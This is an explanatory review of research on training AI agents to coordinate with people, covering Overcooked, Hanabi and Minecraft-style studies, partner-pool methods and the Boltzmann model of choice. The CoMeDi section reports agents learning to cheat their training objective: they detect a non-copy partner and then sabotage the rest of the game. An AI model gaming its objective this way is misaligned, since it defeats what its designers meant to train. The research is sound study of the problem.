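The lead over self-play is less certain than it appears in the main analysis. Some participants, who knew that their partner was an AI, spent their games getting in its way or watching what it would do. Carroll and colleagues suspected that these people were testing the agents' limits and excluded their games, along with those in which the person did nothing or the recording was too short. They removed 41 games in all, in similar numbers for each agent. When they put the uncooperative games back, the clone-trained agent still beat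 the population-based one (p < .01), but its lead over self-play fell just short of significance (p = .06).

The clone-trained agent did less well in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. Carroll and colleagues link this to the clones being very poor models of people in those two kitchens. They explain the result from one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages differently. The clone was good enough there, but the reinforcement learning had gone badly and produced an agent that left most of the hard work to its partner.

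The researchers also checked how well each model predicted what participants did when playing with the agents. The clones predicted participants reasonably well, though much less accurately than they had predicted the proxy. The self-play and population-based policies predicted poorly, and their scores understated how poorly. To avoid numerical problems, the researchers treated any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, which limits the penalty for confident wrong predictions, and these policies made such predictions most often.

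### People adapt and the clone does not

Carroll and colleagues guess that the advantage shrinks with people because people learned to work around the agents' habits. In Cramped Room, for example, a self-play agent carrying a soup always took the same route to the serving area, even when someone was standing in the way. A person can notice this and keep clear, but the proxy reacts only to the current state of the kitchen, so it would keep blocking the agent no matter how many games they played.

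People's adaptation to their partner should help self-play agents most, since those agents' habits are the hardest to fit in with. The clone-trained agent gives people less to work around. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents used only the top pot and waited there for soup while the person filled the bottom one. The clone-trained agent used both pots. In Coordination Ring, it took the shorter route when carrying a dish to collect soup, even if someone was coming towards it, but it usually followed the person's choice of direction when carrying onions. If people can compensate for an inflexible partner and the proxy cannot, a test with the proxy will exaggerate how bad that partner is.

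The conjecture fits what Carroll and colleagues saw, but they did not test it separately, and other explanations are possible. The agents in the user study differed slightly from those in the published simulations, because the researchers found better training settings after the study and reran only the simulations. Some of the difference between the two sets of results may therefore come from the change in agents. The simulation also favoured the clone-trained agent, because its training partner and the proxy were fitted by the same method to play from the same group of people.

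If people do adapt during a game, an agent trained with a clone can't learn to take advantage of it, because the clone doesn't learn from what the agent does. Training never rewards the agent for making its intentions clear early in a game, although this might help with a person.

### What a clone does outside its recordings

The cloning loss measures errors in situations that people reached, but once the clone starts to play, its own moves affect which situations come next. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a robot that grips an object slightly out of line and then sees something that no demonstration contained. The robot hasn't learned what to do from there, so it is more likely to make a second mistake.

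*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from fixed recordings, describes how fast such errors can grow. Suppose that a clone has a probability $\varepsilon$ of making a mistake at each step of a game that lasts $H$ steps. If it recovers at once every time, it makes about $\varepsilon H$ mistakes. In the worst case, the first mistake takes it outside its data for good and every later move is wrong as well. A mistake at step $t$ then costs $H - t + 1$ errors in total, and the expected number is at most

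$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon\,(H - t + 1) \approx \frac{\varepsilon H^2}{2}.$$

With one mistake per thousand moves and a game of 400 steps, the first calculation gives 0.4 errors and the second gives an upper limit of about 80. Doubling the length of the game would double the first figure and quadruple the second. Real clones often recover from mistakes, and Carroll and colleagues used a crude way of helping them recover when they added random moves to free stuck clones.

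An agent in training can also put the clone in situations its data doesn't cover. The recordings show people playing with people, and an agent that is still learning doesn't play like a person. When it does something strange, nobody has checked whether the clone responds as a person would. Reinforcement learning still strengthens the agent's behavior if it earns reward.

A Hanabi agent trained with a model fitted to recorded human play may come to rely on hints that work only because of a quirk in that model, much as self-play agents rely on codes that only their copies share. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) warn in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* that people who play with such an agent may stop playing as they normally would, or give up because their partner seems to make no sense.

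Carroll and colleagues suggest periodically recording people with the current version of the agent and refitting the clone, so that its data cover the situations the agent creates. This would address the problem directly, but it would require new participants in every round, an expense that simulated humans were supposed to avoid.

### Keeping a Hanabi agent close to human play

Hu and colleagues instead gave their agent a reason to avoid moves that people would not make. Let $Q(h,a)$ be the return the agent predicts if it takes action $a$ after observing $h$. An ordinary best response picks the action with the highest $Q$. Their agent picks

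$$\arg\max_a \big[\,Q(h,a) + \lambda \log \pi_{BC}(a \mid h)\,\big],$$

where $\pi_{BC}$ is the clone and $\lambda$ sets how much human likeness counts.

Suppose an odd hint has a predicted return of 18.1 points and an ordinary one 18.0, and people would give them with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.3. Without the second term, the agent chooses the odd hint. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the totals become about 17.4 and 17.9, so it chooses the ordinary one. If the odd hint's predicted return were 19 points, the agent would still give it. The second term mostly affects choices between actions with similar predicted returns, where a small apparent gain is also most likely to come from an error in the clone.

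Hu and colleagues also improved the human model. Clones often play worse than the average of the people they copy, so an agent trained with one may respond poorly to a good player. Their clone scored 19.72 when paired with a copy of itself. They combined it with search, which looks ahead for moves that lead to more points, and used a method called piKL to weigh those points against the clone's estimate of what a person would do. Varying this balance gave them partners of several skill levels, which scored between 21.8 and 22.7 when paired with their own copies. The finished agent also searched during play to avoid serious mistakes in situations it had not trained for.

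In one experiment with people, the agent was paired with strangers of mixed ability and did better than human experts did in the same position. In another, expert players played repeatedly with the agent and with a plain best response to a clone, and they scored higher with the agent. The two agents differed in their training partners, training objective and use of search, so the experiment does not show how much each difference contributed.

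A much simpler clone had already done well with people. For *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, Kantack (2021) recorded 376 of his own decisions in Hanabi. He described each possible move by twelve factors, such as the chance that a card is playable or that a hint singles out a playable card. His program gives each factor a weight and picks the move with the highest weighted total. Kantack adjusted the weights until the program matched his move in 64% of the recorded situations. He then looked for a second set of weights that scored well with this clone as a partner.

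The second program discarded more readily than the clone and put less weight on playing a card that a hint had singled out (1.5, against 3 for the clone and 5 for a version trained with copies of itself). Kantack's explanation is that people, like the clone, sometimes single out cards that are not playable, so a good partner should not treat every such hint as an instruction to play the card.

In a contest at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, 21 people who were new to the program played with it and six other programs. It won with an average of 16.5 points. An off-belief agent, a type that had done well with a cloned human proxy in earlier research, scored about four points less. One player's decisions were evidently enough to produce a useful partner for strangers. But Kantack had chosen the twelve factors with the help of other Hanabi players, so the program contained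 a good deal of human knowledge before it was fitted to any recordings. Twelve weights probably also leave much less room for a private code than a large neural network does.

### Fitted models for an assistant in Minecraft

In Overcooked and Hanabi, the agent knows the team's goal. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) created a *Minecraft*-style game in which a person and an AI assistant build a house together, but only the person can see the plan. The team gains a point for each block that either player correctly places or removes, and loses one for each mistake. The assistant has to infer the plan from the person's actions, and to learn to do this it needs a model of how people build.

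Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 sessions. In half of the sessions people played alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped them. The researchers compared eight human models. Two were trained by reinforcement learning on the reward alone. Three were clones fitted to different parts of the recordings, and three used piKL to combine those clones with search. The table includes both reward-only models and, of the other six, only those that used all the recordings.

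| Human model | Loss when predicting people building alone | House completed after 10 minutes | House completed after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Reward only, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Clone with search | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The reward-only models built too fast and predicted people badly. The clone had the lowest loss, yet after ten minutes it had finished only about half as much of the house as people had. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to small errors that build up as the clone plays. Choosing a human model by loss alone would have meant choosing the clone, even though it builds far too slowly.

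Adding search brought the model's pace close to that of people but made its predictions slightly less accurate. The close match depended on how much weight the researchers chose to give the clone. With more weight on the clone, the model predicted slightly better but completed 65% of the house in ten minutes, compared with 82% and worse predictions when the clone had less weight.

Laidlaw and colleagues next trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with clones and search generally did best, and those trained with the reward-only models did worst. The main comparison was between an assistant trained with the last model in the table and a fine-tuned assistant, which had learned to imitate the experienced helper. In simulation, the human model placed or removed 245 blocks when it built alone, 241 with the fine-tuned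 assistant and 179 with the new assistant. The new assistant had trained with this same human model, so the test favored it.

The result nevertheless held with people. Each of 16 participants built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with each of the two assistants, and with a human expert, in varying order. On average, they rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone.

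This is good evidence that an assistant can learn something useful from a model of five people and then help others. It is weaker evidence about the human model itself, because the two assistants differed in their whole training method and no participant worked with an assistant trained with the plain clone or a reward-only model. The simulations suggest that the choice of human model matters a good deal, but only further tests with people could confirm this.

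### Likeness to people or mere randomness

Carroll and colleagues raise another explanation for their result. A clone acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so it reaches more parts of the kitchen, and an agent that trains with it has to cope with a wider range of situations. The benefit may come from this variety and not from the clone's resemblance to a person.

They thought this unlikely for two reasons. Population-based training should also make an agent more robust, but it had not solved the problem. The planners also had trouble, even though they can work out a plan from any state, so a lack of practice in unfamiliar situations could not explain their failures.

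Neither reason is conclusive. Three agents that learn together may not offer much variety. The first planner's results show that wrong expectations about a partner can do harm by themselves, but the second planner did badly even with a clone fitted to real people. Separating the two explanations would require a training partner that is as random as the clone but plays nothing like a person, which Carroll and colleagues did not include.

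A later experiment outside games comes closer by changing only the simulated human. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train chat assistants in conversation with simulated users. One simulated user was a language model told to act like a person. Another was the same model after further training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. The starting assistant, the scoring of conversations and the learning algorithm stayed the same.

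In a study with 283 people, participants preferred the assistant trained with the fitted user to the starting assistant in 58% of comparisons. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing user to the starting assistant in 51%, which is no clear improvement. When they compared the two trained assistants directly, they preferred the one trained with the fitted user in 57% of comparisons.

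Fitting the simulated user to human data made a difference here, but it still changed both the user's likeness to people and its randomness, because role-playing models tend to write more predictable messages than people do. Suh and colleagues also gave the role-playing user varied personalities and real opening messages, which produced better assistants than plain role-play on a benchmark of real requests. But the assistant trained with the fitted user won 58.5% of comparisons with the best of these assistants, so the added variety recovered only some of the benefit of human data.

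Carroll and colleagues proposed a different test for Overcooked, training a single agent on many kitchens. That variety might lead even self-play to produce behaviour general enough for people to follow. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) later varied both the kitchens and the artificial partners during training. They used a clone only afterwards, as a test partner alongside 73 people.

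## Training an agent with a varied pool of artificial partners

Carroll and colleagues could not rule out that their clones had helped because the clones behaved unpredictably, whether or not they resembled people. A partner pool, a set of fixed artificial partners that an agent trains with, can supply unpredictability without recordings of people. Strouse and colleagues built such a pool for their 2021 Overcooked study and called the method Fictitious Co-Play. People served more soups with the resulting agent than with an agent trained with a human clone. Later researchers have put other kinds of partners in the pool, varied the kitchens, or done both.

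### How Fictitious Co-Play works

People who play with the same agent differ in their habits and skill. When two players meet head-on, for example, they can pass each other in two ways, and a good partner takes whichever one the other player seems to want. A good partner also has to help both experts and people who are still learning. Strouse and colleagues designed their pool to vary in both habits and skill.

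The researchers first trained 32 agents separately by self-play, changing only the random starting values of the neural networks. Because these agents never trained together, they could develop different conventions. The researchers saved a copy of each agent every 10 million steps and kept three of each agent's 100 copies: the untrained agent, the finished agent, and the copy whose score was closest to half the finished agent's. This produced 96 partners from 32 training runs.

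They then froze all 96 and trained a new agent with them, drawing a partner at random for each game. If $\pi_i^k$ is the copy of agent $i$ from stage $k$, the new agent's policy $\pi$ should maximize

$$\frac{1}{96}\sum_{i=1}^{32}\sum_{k=1}^{3} J(\pi, \pi_i^k).$$

The agent does not know which partner it has drawn, and no single convention suits them all. Its network has a memory of earlier steps, so it can learn to watch its partner and adapt. Freezing the partners stops them from learning to adapt to the new agent. Such adaptation can happen in population play, one of the methods that Strouse and colleagues used for comparison, in which 32 agents learn together and tend to end up playing alike.

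### What the unskilled partners add

To find out which kind of variety mattered, Strouse and colleagues trained another agent with only the 32 finished partners. They also varied the partners' networks, giving only some a memory and making some much larger than others. The table gives the average number of soups delivered in 540 steps.

| Test partner | Finished partners only | Finished partners, varied networks | All three stages | All three stages, varied networks |
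|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 4.7 | 7.0 | 10.6 | 9.9 |
| New self-play agents of mixed skill | 6.9 | 8.6 | 11.2 | 11.1 |
| New untrained agents | 1.0 | 3.2 | 8.6 | 8.4 |

Including the earlier stages more than doubled the score with the human proxy. Varying the networks helped only when the earlier stages were missing.

The number of separately trained agents mattered less. A pool of four agents, each included at all three stages, led to 8.4 deliveries with the proxy, compared with 4.7 for a pool of 32 finished agents. With all three stages included, the score rose to 10.6 with 32 agents and only to 10.8 with 128. If different random starts mainly supply different conventions and different stages mainly supply different levels of skill, then most of the improvement came from variety in skill.

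Recordings of the user study suggest why practice with a partner who cannot cook helps. People spent much of each game standing still, which a fully trained self-play agent rarely does, so an agent trained only with efficient partners has had little practice at getting around somebody who is in the way. The Fictitious Co-Play agent moved on 35% of steps when playing with people, more than any other agent, which suggests that it got stuck less often. It also divided its cooking almost evenly between the two pots, as people did, while the other agents strongly preferred one pot.

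### The study with 114 people

Each of the 114 participants played 20 one-minute games, four in each of the five standard kitchens. After every two games, they said which of the two partners they preferred. Unlike in 2019, everyone played with agents from every training method.

Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with the clone-trained, population-play or self-play agents (p < 0.001 in each case). The Fictitious Co-Play agent's lead over the agent trained only with fully trained partners was just as clear. The clone-trained agent beat the self-play agent, as it had in 2019, but did not differ significantly from the population-play agent.

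Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to every other agent, though the evidence that they preferred it to the clone-trained agent is weak (p = 0.047). In the Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination layouts, they sometimes favoured other agents. Preferences did not always match scores. People preferred the clone-trained agent to the population-play agent (p = 0.003) but did not deliver significantly more soups with it.

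### Whether human data are unnecessary

Strouse and colleagues' best agent played well with people even though it had never trained with a person or a clone. At least in these five kitchens, then, an agent does not need a model of people to play well with them, contrary to what the 2019 experiments had suggested. It is less certain that an artificial pool is better than human data, because the clone-trained agent in this comparison relied on little human data.

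Strouse and colleagues recorded five games in each kitchen and divided them between the training clone and the human proxy. They reported 12,000 steps of data per kitchen, compared with 18,000 in 2019, but the real difference was probably larger. Five games of 1,200 steps make 12,000 only if both players' moves are counted, and that total covers both the clone and the proxy. Counted this way, each had about 6,000 moves to learn from, a third of what each clone had in 2019. Strouse and colleagues noticed no difference in how well the clones performed, and theirs did not need the random moves that Carroll and colleagues had used to free stuck players.

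The comparison was also between training with one clone and training with 96 artificial partners, so it could not separate the effect of human likeness from the effect of variety. Training with several different clones would have done so. Strouse and colleagues suggest trying this with people, since earlier research had found that it made agents more robust with new artificial partners. They also made some use of human recordings, since they settled on 32 agents partly by looking at scores with the human proxy.

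A later study by Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, reached a different ranking. In it, 80 people played with nine agents in two kitchens: Counter Circuit and a harder version in which players can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. In the harder kitchen, a clone-trained agent scored higher with people than Fictitious Co-Play and two newer methods that used only artificial pools. The value of human data therefore seems to depend on the task, and perhaps on how many ways of playing are missing from the artificial pool.

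### Partners with hidden preferences

Every partner in a Fictitious Co-Play pool has learned from the game's reward, but people may want something else. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, give an example from a kitchen that accepts either three-onion or three-tomato soup, with the tomatoes further away. All the partners in their Fictitious Co-Play pool learned to cook onions. When a person tried to make tomato soup, the agent trained with this pool kept adding onions, which made the soup worthless.

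Including more random starts would not necessarily have helped, because onion soup was the better choice for anyone pursuing the game's reward. Yu and colleagues instead gave each partner a hidden reward of its own,

$$R_w = w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + \dots + w_m\phi_m.$$

Each $\phi_j$ records whether an event has just happened, such as someone picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and the weight $w_j$ sets how much that event adds to or subtracts from the partner's hidden reward. The researchers drew many sets of weights at random. For each set, they trained two players together, one pursuing the hidden reward and the other the game's reward. They kept the players with hidden rewards, removed those that produced similar events, and trained the final agent with this enlarged pool. The final agent pursued only the game's reward, so it learned to score with partners who might be pursuing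 something else.

Yu and colleagues prove that, for any fixed policy, some hidden reward makes that policy part of an equilibrium. This guarantee is weak because a hidden reward of zero makes every policy equally good, which satisfies the statement without explaining anybody's behaviour. The pool's practical value depends on whether random weights on a short list of events produce preferences that people actually have. The researchers choose that list, so they put some knowledge of people into the pool even without recordings.

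In the human study, participants scored higher with this agent than with the comparison agents and rated it the most helpful. However, the theory covers only people who play in a fixed way, and people often adjust their play to their partner.

### Partners with incompatible conventions

Random starts can also produce many partners that differ in ways of no importance. Two of them might take different routes to the same pot and still work together perfectly. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, therefore count two conventions as different only if players who follow them score badly together. Their method, CoMeDi, adds one convention at a time. To find convention number $n$, it looks for a policy $\pi_n$ that maximizes

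$$J(\pi_n,\pi_n) - a\,J(\pi_n,\pi^*) + b\,J_{\text{mixed}}(\pi_n,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the new convention's score with a copy of itself. The second is its score with $\pi^*$, the most compatible convention found so far, and is subtracted to make the new convention differ from $\pi^*$. The constants $a$ and $b$ weight the second and third terms.

With the first two terms alone, a policy can learn to cheat. For example, a player might start by putting a plate in an odd place, and a copy of the same policy would pick it up. If the partner ignores the plate, the player can tell that it is not playing with a copy and do nothing for the rest of the game. This produces the low score with other conventions that training requires, even though the two strategies may be practically the same.

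The third term, mixed play, discourages this. A random combination of copies and other partners plays the opening moves, and from a random moment onwards both players are copies. An agent that sees an ignored plate can no longer be sure that it will play the rest of the game with a stranger, so sabotage would lose points. Sarkar and colleagues tested this in a small game in which two players on a beam try to land on the same spot. Stepping off the beam ends the game with a large penalty. Without mixed play, a player did this in 16% of games between different conventions, but adding mixed play stopped it.

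Sarkar and colleagues then trained a single agent, the CoMeDi agent, partly by self-play and partly by imitating all the conventions in the pool, and tested it with 25 people. In Coordination Ring it averaged 3.68 points, compared with 2.48 for the version without mixed play and 2.08 for self-play. An agent trained with a pool whose members merely chose different actions averaged 2.24. People averaged 3.25 with a human expert as their partner, slightly less than with the CoMeDi agent (p = 0.045). The study did not test Fictitious Co-Play, so it does not show that searching for incompatible conventions works better than training partners from different random starts.

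Liang and colleagues later found that, in their kitchen with two ingredients, CoMeDi's search failed to produce any partner that used tomatoes. They explain that an onion cook and a tomato cook can spoil a pot beyond recovery, and that CoMeDi's training works against a pool containing both. The CoMeDi agent played poorly with people in that kitchen.

### Partners from a generative model

A pool of separate agents contains only the strategies that somebody has trained. Liang and colleagues' method, GAMMA, uses such a pool to train a model that can generate new partners. An encoder compresses the record of a game into a short list of numbers, $z$, that summarizes how a player behaves. A decoder then uses $z$ and the game so far to predict the player's next move. Training makes these predictions accurate while keeping the values of $z$ close to a normal distribution. Giving the decoder a random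 $z$ from that distribution produces a new style of play, often somewhere between the styles of the original agents.

If $\pi_z$ is the partner that the decoder produces from $z$, the final agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,I)}\, J(\pi, \pi_z).$$

The agent plays each game with a partner newly sampled from the model, which can also use recordings of human games. Liang and colleagues encoded a small number of these games, averaged the resulting values to get $\bar z$, and sampled partners from around $\bar z$ instead of around zero. They also fine-tuned the model on the human games. The artificial pool supplied most of the data, and the recordings shifted the model towards the styles people use.

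When playing with people in the harder kitchen, an agent trained directly with one kind of artificial pool scored 64, while one trained with partners generated from the same pool scored 88. The agent whose partners were sampled from close to human play did best, scoring 60% more than the best existing method in Counter Circuit and 43% more in the harder kitchen. Human recordings alone were less useful, since a generative model fitted only to them improved on the ordinary clone in just one of the two kitchens.

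The model cannot generate a strategy that has nothing in common with its training data. When Liang and colleagues fitted it to the CoMeDi pool, whose partners ignored tomatoes, the generated partners ignored tomatoes too.

### Inferring the partner's strategy during play

All these agents have to infer implicitly what kind of partner they have. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, made this step explicit in a method called TALENTS. They fitted a similar generative model to games between artificial agents and sorted the values of $z$ into $K$ clusters, each representing a type of partner. During training, the agent was given its partner's type and learned a response to each type.

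With a new partner, the agent has to infer the type. It gives each type $c$ a weight $w_c$, starting with equal weights. After every move it checks the probability $p_c$ that type $c$ had assigned to what the partner did, and updates the weights:

$$w_c \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\frac{w_c\,p_c^{\eta}}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j^{\eta}} + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

The constant $\eta$ sets how much one move affects the weights, and $\alpha$ is a small share of the total weight that the agent spreads evenly over all types. The agent then plays its response to the type with the highest weight.

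Suppose there are two types, $\eta$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The partner makes a move that has probability 0.6 under the first type and 0.1 under the second. The weights go from 0.5 each to about 0.82 and 0.18. However long the partner plays like the first type, the second type's weight never falls below 0.05. If the partner then starts making moves that favour the second type just as strongly, the second type has the larger weight after two moves. Without the shared portion, its weight would be so close to zero by the time of the switch that recovery could take most of the game. Li and colleagues confirmed with artificial partners that an agent without sharing failed to adjust when they replaced its partner halfway through.

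The researchers recruited 119 people, who each played one four-minute round with TALENTS, one with GAMMA and one with a plain best response to a pool of partners. The agents were slowed down because people made only three or four moves in the time an agent could make ten. Teams scored significantly higher with TALENTS than with either other agent, and people found TALENTS more fluent and trustworthy than the plain best response. Neither TALENTS nor this version of GAMMA used human recordings, so the study does not show how TALENTS would compare with a GAMMA agent whose training partners resembled human play.

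In Forced Coordination with artificial partners, the method scored lower than the plain best response, whichever pool the agents had trained with. Li and colleagues think that many of the generated partners there were too unskilled for the agent to earn much reward and learn from it. Variety can therefore be a disadvantage in a kitchen where nobody can score alone.

### Unfamiliar situations or unfamiliar conventions

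An agent can fail with an unfamiliar partner because the partner follows a different convention or creates a situation the agent has never seen. For example, an onion left on a counter can confuse an agent that trained with copies of itself if those copies never put one there, even if no convention is involved.

Gessler and colleagues argue in their 2025 OvercookedV2 paper that unfamiliar situations cause much of the trouble agents have with new partners in the original game. They kept self-play but added some of the situations an unknown partner might create. Agents trained separately in this way coordinated well with one another. If practice in more situations is enough, agents may not need a pool of partners with different conventions. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original Overcooked is a poor test of zero-shot coordination, and their new version adds chance and private information.

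The results of Fictitious Co-Play fit this explanation. Unskilled partners leave things in odd places and stand in awkward spots, and including them helped far more than including additional fully trained agents. The results also fit Strouse and colleagues' explanation that agents need practice with different levels of skill. Unskilled partners provide both unusual situations and a different level of skill, so the ablation cannot separate the two explanations.

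Changing the kitchen also creates new situations. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained a single self-play agent across a large number of computer-generated kitchens, much as Carroll and colleagues had proposed in 2019. According to Zhang and colleagues, the agent coordinated effectively with people even though it was trained without a partner pool. This may be because a habit such as always using the top pot is of little use when the next kitchen has its pots somewhere else.

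Training in a few kitchens does not seem to be enough. The self-play agents of Strouse and colleagues also trained in all five standard kitchens, and they were still the worst partners for people. With so few kitchens, an agent can presumably learn separate habits for each.

Training in many kitchens does not remove conventions altogether. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) paired agents from separate runs of the same training method. Agents trained with Jha and colleagues' method scored 52 in Counter Circuit and 81 in Forced Coordination, compared with 107 and 140 for agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play. Jha and colleagues' method scored slightly lower than Fictitious Co-Play in Cramped Room and slightly higher in Coordination Ring.

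Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in a simple game with two goals, where both players must go to the same one. Self-play agents trained with many goal positions did well with new positions but worse with new partners. In Coordination Ring, some agents trained across many kitchens tended to go clockwise and others anticlockwise.

Zhang and colleagues therefore combined both kinds of variety. They trained six self-play agents across generated kitchens and saved copies of each at three stages of training. They then trained a final agent with this frozen pool, also across generated kitchens. Jha and colleagues had tried a similar combination without much success. Zhang and colleagues added a task in which the agent predicts the kitchen's state after the next step, which it can do well only by anticipating its partner's move. Without this task, the agents did clearly worse with partners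 from separate training runs.

In the goal game, with new partners and new positions, self-play across many positions earned about half as much as the combined method. In Overcooked, 73 people each played with six agents, including Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and the agent of Jha and colleagues, in one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The combined method scored highest on average, and people rated it the most adaptive and least frustrating. It had never trained in either kitchen, while the Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi agents had trained in the kitchen where they played with people.

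This is good evidence that the two kinds of variety work well together. However, people did not play with a version that lacked the prediction task, so how much that task contributed to the benefit with human partners is unknown. The study also had no clone-trained agent, so it does not show how the combined method compares with training on human data.

### Whether the partners have to resemble people

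Artificial partners can be useful for training even when they behave very unlike people. Kang and colleagues trained partners to cook while avoiding a situation picked from earlier play, such as being in a certain spot, so that they had to find another way to make the soup. People don't play under such rules, but when 40 people played with an agent trained with these partners, it outscored the other methods in all five standard kitchens and had the fewest collisions with people per soup delivered. The comparison included Fictitious Co-Play, GAMMA and the method of Jha and colleagues, but not a clone-trained agent.

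A pool can also contain many partners that play like no real person. Sarkar and colleagues checked which of their eight conventions people seemed to follow in Coordination Ring. Of the moments when play clearly pointed to one convention, half matched the first, which came from ordinary self-play, and a quarter matched the third. Three conventions never appeared. Twenty of the 25 participants mostly followed the first convention, but none followed any one convention all the time. The agent probably benefited from learning the few conventions people used and from practicing situations in which a partner departs from them.

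A more varied pool does not always produce a better agent, at least by the usual measure of variety. Zhang and colleagues calculated how much the members of each pool disagreed about what to do in the same situation. The CoMeDi pool scored 0.429, the Fictitious Co-Play pool 0.309 and their own 0.299, yet their agent did best with people. Disagreement therefore did not determine the ranking, but it may still help, since the agents also differed in the kitchens they had trained in and in the prediction task.

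It seems to help if artificial partners resemble people in some ways. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict, from their agent's internal network activity, whether its artificial partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training. When they applied the classifier to games with people, those it placed in the late stage reported the most experience with Overcooked on average. The match was loose, but it suggests that partly trained agents have something in common with inexperienced people, which may be part of why such agents make good training partners.

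How closely artificial partners resemble people matters most when people do something that no artificial partner would learn to do. Fictitious Co-Play failed the person who wanted tomato soup because no partner in its pool tried to make it. Researchers can use recordings of people to find missing strategies, and the best agent in the study by Liang and colleagues used both an artificial pool and recordings. In Overcooked, then, a pool has to produce the same situations that people do, even if its members choose their moves differently.

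This may not hold in other games. All of these studies with people used versions of Overcooked, where an agent can see what its partner is doing and often recover from a wrong guess. In Hanabi, partners in a varied pool might use the same hint to mean different things, but the agent would still have to find out which meaning a person intended before playing a card that could lose the team a life.

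## The Boltzmann model of human choice and how goals are inferred with it

To infer a person's goal by inverse reinforcement learning, an AI system needs a model of how people choose. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) call Boltzmann rationality the most popular model in which choices are partly random. A Boltzmann-rational person makes mistakes, but makes serious ones less often than minor ones.

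### The formula

Suppose that a person in situation $s$ has several actions to choose from. The probability that they choose action $a$ is

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the action's value, the total reward the person can expect if they take it and choose well from then on. The exponential function, exp, turns each value into a positive weight. Dividing by the sum over every available action $a'$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Researchers often leave out this sum and write $P(a \mid s) \propto \exp(\beta Q(s,a))$, where $\propto$ means "proportional to".

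The rationality parameter, $\beta$, sets how strongly values affect choices. For two actions $a$ and $b$, dividing one probability by the other cancels the denominator:

$$\frac{P(a \mid s)}{P(b \mid s)} = \exp\big(\beta\,[Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)]\big).$$

Only the difference in value matters. If one action is worth 2 more than the other, the formula gives these probabilities:

| β | Chooses the better action | Chooses the worse action |
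|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 88% | 12% |
| 10 | Almost always | About 2 times in a billion |

The model also predicts that people make larger mistakes less often. With $\beta = 1$, increasing the difference in value between two actions from 2 to 4 reduces the chance of choosing the worse one from 12% to about 2%.

### Where the formula comes from

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the underlying rule in 1959. He started from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. If someone picks tea twice as often as coffee, adding juice to the menu should leave that ratio at two to one. When every option has some chance of being the choice, the axiom implies that each option $o$ has a positive desirability $v(o)$, and that

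$$P(o) = \frac{v(o)}{\sum_{o'} v(o')}.$$

As Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) explain in *LESS is More*, making desirability the exponential of reward gives the Luce-Shepard choice rule. Researchers call this rule the Boltzmann model when they apply it to a robot's or a person's movements. The name comes from physics, where the same formula gives the probability of each state of a system. Reward corresponds to negative energy and $1/\beta$ to temperature, so choices become more random as the temperature rises.

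Other assumptions lead to the same formula. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it for a person who settles for a result that is good enough. The Boltzmann formula describes the least predictable pattern of choice among all those whose average reward falls short of the best by a given amount. A person who accepts a larger shortfall has a smaller $\beta$. These derivations make the formula a reasonable default when researchers know little about how someone chooses, but they are not evidence that people choose this way.

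Luce's axiom is also known to predict poorly when some options closely resemble one another. Bobu and colleagues give the example of two equally good paths around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. The formula predicts that half of all people will go left. If two more paths are added that are nearly identical to the one on the right and just as good, it predicts that only a quarter will. In an online study with three similar paths on the right, 41% of participants went left, whereas the formula predicted 23%.

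### Choosing a whole trajectory

The formula can also describe a choice between complete courses of action, or trajectories. If $R(\xi)$ is the total reward along trajectory $\xi$, then

$$P(\xi) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi'} \exp(\beta R(\xi'))}.$$

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used this version to study taxi drivers. They described each route by features $f(\xi)$, such as the miles of each type of road and the number of left turns. The reward was a weighted sum of these features, $R(\xi) = \theta \cdot f(\xi)$, and they wanted to infer the weights $\theta$.

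Ziebart and colleagues looked for a probability distribution over routes whose average features matched those of the drivers' routes. Many distributions meet this condition. They chose the one with the highest entropy, which is the least predictable, because it adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the averages. That distribution has the exponential form above, with $\beta$ equal to 1.

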